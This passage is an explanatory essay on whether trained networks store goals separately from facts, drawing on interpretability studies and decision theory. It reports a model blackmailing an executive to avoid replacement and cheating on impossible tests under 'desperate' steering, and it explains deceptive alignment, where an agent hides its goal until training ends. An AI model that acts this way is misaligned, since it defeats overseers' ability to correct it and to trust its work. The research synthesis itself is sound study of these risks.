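A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace trained probes to recognise harmful requests at 39 stages in the training of a language model, Olmo 3 7B. Even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, the probes scored about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between roughly 0.6 and 0.8, so the probes had mostly been responding to telltale words.

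This risk may grow with the size of the network. Landau and Keren (2026) describe a proof in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and whatever a researcher is looking for. They argue that we have to look at what later parts of the network use a state for to know what it represents. A clean separation of the two roles under steering is therefore usually better evidence than a failure to find one.

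### Harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, although it would be natural for them to use a single state, "harmful request, refuse". Researchers had already found a direction in these models' activations that makes them refuse, and had often assumed that it represented harmfulness too.

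The researchers studied Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2, reading each model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes later because the chat format adds markers after the request. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the researchers looked at the exceptions. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, and those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, and those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

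Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. They report that in Llama2 the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the directions by refusals alone. They therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The table shows the typical results for a harmless request, such as help with baking a cake.

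| Direction added | Response to the request | Could the request cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | "No" |

The harmfulness direction also made the models say "Certainly", so it can't be just a push to refuse. It seems to change something the models use both to decide whether to help and to answer a question about harm, much as the robot uses "the floor is wet" both to set its speed and to message the cleaners. This is good evidence of a descriptive state that isn't tied to one response.

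The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the models' judgement is weaker, because "No" is both the right answer about a harmless request and a word that models use to refuse. Zhao and colleagues' slides on the work show that adding the refusal direction also produces "No" when the request is harmful and the model would otherwise say "Certainly". Adding this direction is unlikely to make a harmful request seem harmless. More plausibly, as they suggest, it directly triggers refusal words. But then it would produce "No" for a harmless request even if it had also made the request seem harmful. Using "A" and "B" as the answers would avoid this problem, since neither sounds like a refusal.

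This explanation also makes it less clear that the refusal direction is a directive. On Ward's test, a directive state must be able to bring about its outcome in different ways. A state that directed a model to withhold help could lead it to apologise, change the subject or give a deliberately incomplete answer, depending on the situation. A state that only makes words like "No" and "Sorry" more likely is closer to a trigger than a directive.

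There is also some doubt about which token to read harmfulness from. In 71 of the 75 training runs examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), a harm direction read at the request's last token mostly reflected which token that was. Zhao and colleagues' steering results are harder to explain this way, because it is not obvious why steering with a pattern that only marked the last token would change a model's answer about harm.

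*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness direction can vary with the type of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This fits the idea that the harmfulness direction represents a fact and the refusal direction represents a response, because many different facts would then lead to the same response. Similarly, Martínez and Klein think many different threats to the body lead to the same command to protect it.

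*HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable, and presents a fine-tuning method that couples them. The coupled states may still be distinct, just as a person who always acts on a belief still has the belief. But the method suggests that training partly determines how tightly a network connects a fact to a response.

### Instructions without the material

Language models can also represent an instruction separately from what it applies to. If a prompt reads "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a model will probably continue with "down" without being told to give opposites. Todd and colleagues found in 2024 that a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, are responsible for much of this behavior. Adding these heads' outputs together gives a "function vector", as *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and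 Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) explains. When researchers add this vector to an unrelated prompt, the model performs the task there.

Suppose we add the vector for opposites to a prompt that contains only "tall", and the model outputs "short". If we change the word to "early", it should output "late". If we keep "tall" but swap in a vector for translating into French, it should output "grand". We can therefore change the word and the task independently.

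Researchers find such vectors in several ways. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts function vectors, which come from selected attention heads, with "task vectors", which come directly from a model's activations. Both can change what a model does. Most work averages over many prompts, but *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) takes a vector from a single prompt. It then adds the vector to a prompt that gives no useful clue about the task and checks whether the right answer becomes the most probable one.

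Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports working function vectors from Qwen3 models but not from Gemma3. Gemma3 may store instructions differently, or the method may need adjusting for it. Even in Qwen3, the vectors mostly worked only when they were taken from the colons just before an answer. The model therefore seems to assemble the instruction when it needs it rather than keep it active throughout.

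Function vectors are weaker evidence against undivided states than they first appear. The vector for opposites is separate from the word "tall", but it might still both describe the examples in the prompt ("these pairs are opposites") and direct the next answer ("give the opposite"). A hen's call can likewise both describe and direct, even though it is separate from a chick's information about where the chick is standing.

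One way to investigate this is to check whether the model represents the relation itself somewhere else. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads that cause a model to perform a task with the heads that represent the underlying concept similarly across formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. There was almost no overlap between the 20 highest-ranked heads of each kind. So a model may have a general record of a relation like "opposite" as well as a state that makes it produce opposites. But the tests that identified the heads causing the model's answers did not pick out the heads that carry the general record, so we don't yet know whether the model uses that record as a fact.

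### Cheese in a maze

States that both describe the world and direct action seem more likely in a small agent with a single job. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one such agent, a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

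About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Eleven of them showed where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in all eleven with activations from another maze and checked whether this changed the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

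When the researchers set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more effectively than any of their edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

The channels could be a single state that both represents where the cheese is and directs the agent there. But they might only represent the cheese's location, while later layers make the agent go to it. The experiments fit either account. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but one of their results suggests a more descriptive reading. When they subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, the agent often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. They concluded that the subtraction probably stops the network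 from detecting cheese at that location, which would change its information about the maze rather than its goal.

There is also some evidence that the agent decides separately whether to pursue the cheese. It sometimes ignored the location the researchers had edited in, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. So a signal for the cheese's location doesn't always produce movement towards it, but the same could be true of a pushmi-pullyu state that leads to action only under certain conditions.

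Mini and colleagues also combined two edits to make the agent ignore the cheese and head for the corner. This suggests that the network can keep two goals separate, but it doesn't show that the network separates either goal from the facts.

The two-way test is hard to run here because the network uses the cheese's location for only one purpose. Researchers could add a second by training a network to approach cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others. But this training might itself cause the network to separate the location from the response, and then we would learn little about the original network.

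### Emotion vectors

Some recent candidates for pushmi-pullyu representations come from a large language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the result an "emotion vector", though they don't claim that the model feels anything.

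These vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

The vectors also affect behaviour. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, while adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that it couldn't pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed "desperate"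 and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. Without steering, "desperate" tended to become more active as the model kept failing a test and less active once a cheat had worked.

The "desperate" vector both registers that things are going badly and makes drastic action more likely, so it looks like a pushmi-pullyu representation. But it is also active when a user or a fictional character is desperate, and this needn't make the model act desperately. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's. The emotion vectors' activity at the end of these messages correlated only weakly (0.11) with their activity just before the reply. Their activity just before the reply correlated strongly (0.87) with the emotional tone of what the model then wrote.

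The vectors therefore seem mostly to describe the emotion in the text while the model is reading, and to help prepare the response just before it replies. A vector that can do either job is more like a concept than a complete representation. Chalmers similarly argues that finding that a concept is active in an AI system doesn't show whether the system believes something, wants it or is only supposing it.

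A single vector can affect several kinds of behavior. The "desperate" vector, for example, affects blackmail, cheating and how harsh the model's replies are. The vectors also represent more than whether things are going well or badly, since strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely. Their effects resemble those of a mood, which changes how someone deals with many situations.

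Another experiment measured the model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of activities and using its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The "blissful" vector might have made the activity seem more pleasant, or it might have made the model favour the activity directly. The ratings can't distinguish between these two effects, and a single evaluation that both describes and directs would produce both.

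A less prominent finding may be a better candidate for an undivided state. In conversations, the model represents the other speaker's emotions along different directions from the current speaker's. The other speaker's directions also seem to carry information about how the current speaker might react. If the user is panicking, for example, the same state might both represent the panic and prepare a soothing reply. Researchers could test this by strengthening the state and asking the model to name the user's emotion without responding to it. They could also look for a change that makes the model more soothing without making it report more panic.

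These representations probably come mostly from the model's first stage of training. Knowing that a character is desperate helps predict what the character will do, so this training would lead the model to connect emotions with behaviour before it starts acting as an assistant. When the model later writes as the assistant, a state it would have used to predict a character's behaviour helps produce the assistant's behaviour.

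### Small agents and language models

If many uses for a fact encourage a network to represent it separately, large language models should have more separate facts than small agents do. The results for harmfulness and the maze network fit this expectation. But researchers can ask a language model about a fact and compare its answer with what it does, while a maze agent can only move. Even if both networks stored facts separately, this would be much easier to show in the language model.

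The Sokoban agents have the same limitation, because they can move boxes but can't report where the boxes will end up. If an agent could do both, it would be much easier to test whether it represents where the boxes will end up separately from the moves it will make.

The experiments therefore don't support the claim that trained networks mostly hold undivided states. The work on harmfulness covers three language models, and the detailed studies of the maze agent and of emotion vectors cover one network each. Function vectors have been found in more models, but those experiments mainly separate a task from its material. None of these studies gives a clear result for both halves of the two-way test, and nobody has tried to count how many of a network's states would pass it.

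Findings also depend on what researchers look for. Chalmers notes that work on the attitudes of AI systems has mostly concerned belief and knowledge, with little on goals or other attitudes. Researchers need labelled examples to build a probe, and the labels are usually ordinary human categories such as "harmful" or "desperate". A state that meant something like "harmful, so refuse" could therefore be identified as harmfulness in one study and as refusal in another, without either study showing that it was a single state.

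## Is it a mistake to ask which part of a network is its goal?

Researchers look for a network's goal mainly because training might give it a different goal from the one its developers intended. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe this worry in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In one of their examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to doors or to red things, and nobody could tell which by watching it in those mazes. If the doors were blue and other objects were red, an agent that had learned to go to red things would ignore the doors.

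Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that score well. They call a trained network that also searches in this way a "mesa-optimizer" and the objective inside it a "mesa-objective". Training selects networks by their behavior, so a network can do well in training with a mesa-objective its developers didn't intend.

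Their most worrying case, deceptive alignment, requires the network's objective to be separate from its knowledge. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B. It will cross the grid five times, and the developers can change its goal only after the first or second crossing. If it goes to B first, they will change its goal and it will reach B only once. It can reach B three times by going to A twice first. To work this out, the agent has to know that its developers reward reaching A, while its own goal remains B.

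Hubinger and colleagues think that some systems have no mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it, and they think that plants carry out heuristics that evolution has selected. A network that worked entirely by undivided states would be more like a plant, and its developers would find no mesa-objective in it.

### The sceptical argument

Someone who thinks the search is misguided could argue as follows:

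1. Training keeps a network's states because of the behaviour they produce in particular situations, so it can create states that describe a situation and direct the response to it at once.
2. No part of such a state is only the fact or only the goal.
3. If all of a network's behaviour comes from such states, no component stores its goal separately from what it takes to be true.
4. For such a network, "Which component is the goal?" has no correct answer.

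The weak point is the "if" in the third step. No experiment has shown that a large network works entirely this way, and chat models seem to represent at least one fact, whether a request is harmful, separately from their response to it.

An agent whose only relevant state is "cheese there, go to it" still has a directive, and we could find the state that carries it. Our only mistake would be to expect that state to be separate from the agent's information about the cheese.

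Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raise a related doubt in "Against goal realism", a section of their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They are answering the argument that AI systems are likely to scheme against people because so many different goals would give a system reason to do so. Counting goals this way assumes that a goal could vary while the rest of the network stayed the same. That would make little sense for a network with only undivided states, because giving it a new goal would also change what it knew.

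### Hidden, undetermined or absent

People who say that we can't find a network's goal may mean different things. The goal may be there but hard to find, in which case better tools would help. Or the network's behaviour may fit several goals equally well, so we would have to look inside to find out which it has. The sceptical claim is stronger: there is no separate goal to find. Results about behaviour don't establish this.

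Some uncertainty about how to interpret behaviour is easy to remove. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps pressing a button, which always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Its goal might be to press the button or to light the lamp. Someone could find out which by disconnecting the lamp, provided the agent noticed. Other cases are harder, because an observer can explain every choice in two ways by attributing different beliefs to the agent.

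### Two explanations of the same choices

Suppose an agent can choose to have a bottle of water delivered tomorrow only if it is hot or only if it is cold, and it chooses hot. Decision theorists explain such choices with probabilities, which measure what the agent believes, and utilities, which measure how much it values each outcome. The agent is supposed to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which here is the probability of that weather multiplied by the utility of having water in it.

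| Explanation | Day | Probability | Utility of water | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water matters more in the heat | Hot | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| | Cold | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| A hot day is more likely | Hot | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| | Cold | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

Probability times utility is the same in both explanations, so both predict that the agent will choose the hot day. Offering the agent other goods wouldn't help us tell the explanations apart. We can turn the first into the second by multiplying the utility of everything on a hot day by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the utility of everything on a cold day by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. This keeps probability times utility the same for every good. A similar change would work for any other probabilities above zero.

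*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains why this troubles decision theorists. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem recovers a person's exact probabilities from her choices only if we assume that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world. Her choices can't confirm this assumption, and it is obviously unreasonable for something like water, which is more useful to her on a hot day.

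Even the choice of currency can affect the probabilities an economist infers from someone's preferences. Suppose a crown and a dollar have the same value in a wet year, but a dollar is worth two crowns in a dry year. A woman doesn't care whether she gets a crown if the year is wet or a crown if it is dry. An economist who assumes that a crown is equally useful to her in both years will conclude that she gives a wet year a probability of ½. But a crown is worth only half a dollar in a dry year, so an economist who assumes instead that a dollar is equally useful to her in both years will conclude that the probability is ⅓.

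We can learn more from behaviour if the agent can influence what happens. Suppose the agent with the water could raise the chance of a hot day by 0.1, and knew it would get a bottle whatever the weather. If water is worth 8 to it in the heat and 2 in the cold, having the bottle increases the value of that change by 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 0.6. If water is worth 5 on either day, the bottle doesn't affect the value of the change. We could therefore distinguish the explanations by testing whether the agent would give up more for a higher chance of a hot day when it knew it would get water.

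Many theorists have held that this is the only way to identify beliefs from choices. Baccelli disagrees, and argues that we can sometimes identify the beliefs of agents that don't maximise expected utility, even if those agents have no influence over events. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, reaches a similar conclusion. But all these methods assume that the agent chooses according to a particular kind of rule, and we may not know whether a trained network does.

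### When actions have probabilities too

Savage's theory gives probabilities only to states of the world. In a theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, an agent gives a probability and a value to every event, including its own actions. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) points out that an agent's preferences in this theory don't determine a single probability function. The same preferences can therefore also fit different beliefs, if the values are changed to match.

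In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski describes a traveller who can take a left or a right path. In "Left World", the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In "Right World", the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left one to a swamp. Demski changes the probabilities and values by rotating a diagram, but a simpler change of the same kind is to multiply each probability by 1 − V/2, where V is the outcome's value, and divide that value by the same factor.

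| Outcome | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden city (left path) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Bandits (right path) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Village (right path) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Swamp (left path) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |

With the original numbers, the left path has an average value of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. With the new ones, the values are about 0.29 and −0.22, so the traveller goes left either way. But the new numbers have a strange implication. If she takes the left path, there is a 71% chance that she is in Right World, where that path leads to the swamp. Under these beliefs, her choice of path is evidence about which world she is in, although nothing connects the two.

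We would normally reject the new numbers for this reason. That is sensible, but it assumes something about what people are likely to believe, which we can't infer from her preferences alone.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work when inferring what someone wants from her behaviour. They divide an explanation of her behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which includes all her biases and mistakes and turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

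For example, a woman who usually wins at chess might want to win and be good at it, or she might want to lose and be so bad at losing that she keeps playing winning moves. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Adding just two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program for the first explanation into a program for the second, so the two are about equally simple.

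Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. In one, the woman wants nothing and her planner always outputs whatever she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does, for its own sake. A sensible explanation has to describe her biases, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

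Unlike the uncertainty about the button and the lamp, this problem may remain even if we observe the agent in more situations. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about what someone else wants.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make the stronger assumption that a world model guides what the agent does. Even then, they find limits on how well anyone can predict its behaviour in a new environment from past behaviour alone.

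None of this shows that there is no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about failing to distinguish a person's true reward function from false ones, so they assume she has a true one.

### Looking inside

Two agents that make the same choices can work differently. In one, an engineer might find a stored probability of 0.5 that changes with the weather forecast, and stored utilities of 8 and 2 that change when the agent has had enough to drink. This would be good evidence that the agent values water more in the heat. In the other, the engineer might find a probability of 0.8 and a single utility of 5.

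A third agent might store only the products, 4 and 1. It would make the same choices, but neither explanation would describe how it works. A new forecast and a full water tank would both have to change the same two numbers, much as changes in a lever's effects and in the worth of food change the same action value. For this agent, the question of how much of the 4 is belief and how much is desire has no answer. We would have to look inside the agent to find this out, because it behaves the same way as the other two.

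Philosophers disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use to work out a person's beliefs and desires. Chalmers contrasts two versions of this problem from the 1970s. Donald Davidson started from the person's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about them. Lewis's version suits neural networks better, because researchers can record everything that happens inside a network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists also distinguish preferences from choices, and treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices.

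Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. Some grids contained a key that was useless because there was no door to unlock. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time.

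We can't tell from these moves whether the agent had acquired a goal of collecting keys or wrongly treated the key as useful for reaching the square. Evidence from inside the network might help. In other tests, the team trained probes on the model's activations and recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal square. The agent's moves broadly fit this map, even when they weren't the best moves on the real grid. If a probe found that the model represented a locked door where there was none, a false belief would explain why the agent pursued the key.

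However, an agent can record where the goal square is without having the goal of reaching it. The prompt told this agent to go to the square, but an agent told to avoid it would also need to know where it was. So the study gives better evidence about what the agent takes to be true than about where, if anywhere, it stores what it is trying to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that internal evidence can settle the matter. If a mouse heads for some cheese, it might want this piece, any cheese or just something to eat. They argue that neither behaviour nor probes can separate a goal from slightly more or less specific versions of it, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a problem for anyone who wants an exact description of a goal, but representations of facts have the same problem, since the mouse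 may represent the object as cheese or only as food. We can still find that one state changes when the cheese moves and another changes when the mouse is full.

### Partly separate goals

A network can keep some facts and goals separate and combine others in a single state. A warehouse robot might use one map for hundreds of errands, and also have a single state that both registers an obstacle and makes the robot brake. It would make sense to ask which component holds the robot's current errand, but the braking state would have no separate part that is the goal.

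A system's goal can also be only partly separate from its predictions. If developers changed the value of food in an agent that uses the successor representation, they would change its goal cleanly, but some of its predictions would still suit the old goal.

Even a separate goal can have facts built into it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people care directly about food and avoiding pain, without having to work out that these help them pass on their genes. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to reason that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce her chances of having them twenty years later. Evolution has in effect built the conclusions of such reasoning into people's desires. The fact that food helps a person pass on her genes explains why she wants it, but wanting food doesn't mean she knows that fact or can reason from it.

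### Goals of whole systems

A system might also have a goal that none of its parts stores. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and aims at a target temperature. If it has a dial, the dial's setting stores the goal. But a manufacturer could leave out the dial and use a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch at 70 degrees. The strip's bending both registers that the room is too cold and turns on the heating. The thermostat as a whole still keeps the room at 70 degrees, and calling this its goal helps us predict what it will do if someone opens a window.

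The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour. A 2024 paper by MacDermott and colleagues turns this idea into a measure. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, a decision is more directed at a goal the better we can predict it by assuming it is the best way to achieve that goal. A mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score for pursuing cheese, and one that always has a single best move and makes it gets the highest.

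This measure can confuse ability with motivation, because a clumsy mouse may want cheese and still go the wrong way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means it used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A language model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

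Such measures make it reasonable to say that a network with only undivided states has a goal, but they have limits. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze in which every route takes the mouse into a black hole, so moving at random gets it there as well as any other strategy. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole then depends on how we set up the measure. And even if an agent scores high for pursuing a goal, we still don't know which part of the agent to change.

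We can reasonably ask which part of a network is its goal, as long as we don't assume that some part must be. For the agent that stores only 4 and 1, or the thermostat without a dial, it is better to ask what the whole system tends to bring about, and in what range of conditions.

### Reading and editing goals

Developers looking for a network's goals might use a probe and find that the network represents what they reward. This alone can't show whether the network has adopted that objective or, as in deceptive alignment, only has information about it.

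Editing goals is riskier, because an edit may change more than developers intend. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that has learned to collect as much dust as possible, and so starts vacuuming the soil out of plant pots. If the robot stored this goal separately, developers could change it without changing the robot's knowledge. But suppose the robot has a single state, "dirt here, vacuum it". Weakening that state would save the plants, but would also make the robot worse at detecting dirt. If its reports depended on the same state, it might then report that a floor covered in soil was clean. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it gives developers a reason to check whether a network has lost knowledge after they edit its goals.

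An edit can also change behaviour without changing the goal. Another of Hubinger and colleagues' robots has the goal of reducing the total amount of stuff in existence, and cleans because it wrongly believes that picking up dirt destroys it. If its developers corrected this belief, it would stop cleaning. They might conclude that they had weakened its desire to clean, or that its belief and its motivation were a single state. They could test this by giving it a real way to destroy things, such as an incinerator. A robot whose goal was separate from its belief might start using it, whereas one that had lost a single state combining the two would have no reason to.

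A network without a separate goal could still be unsafe. An agent that had learned only "red thing there, go to it" would still walk past a blue door. It would be less able than a mesa-optimizer to find new ways of reaching red things, and it couldn't work out for itself that it should hide its goal until training ended. But developers would have no single objective to correct, and might have to find and retrain many states one at a time.
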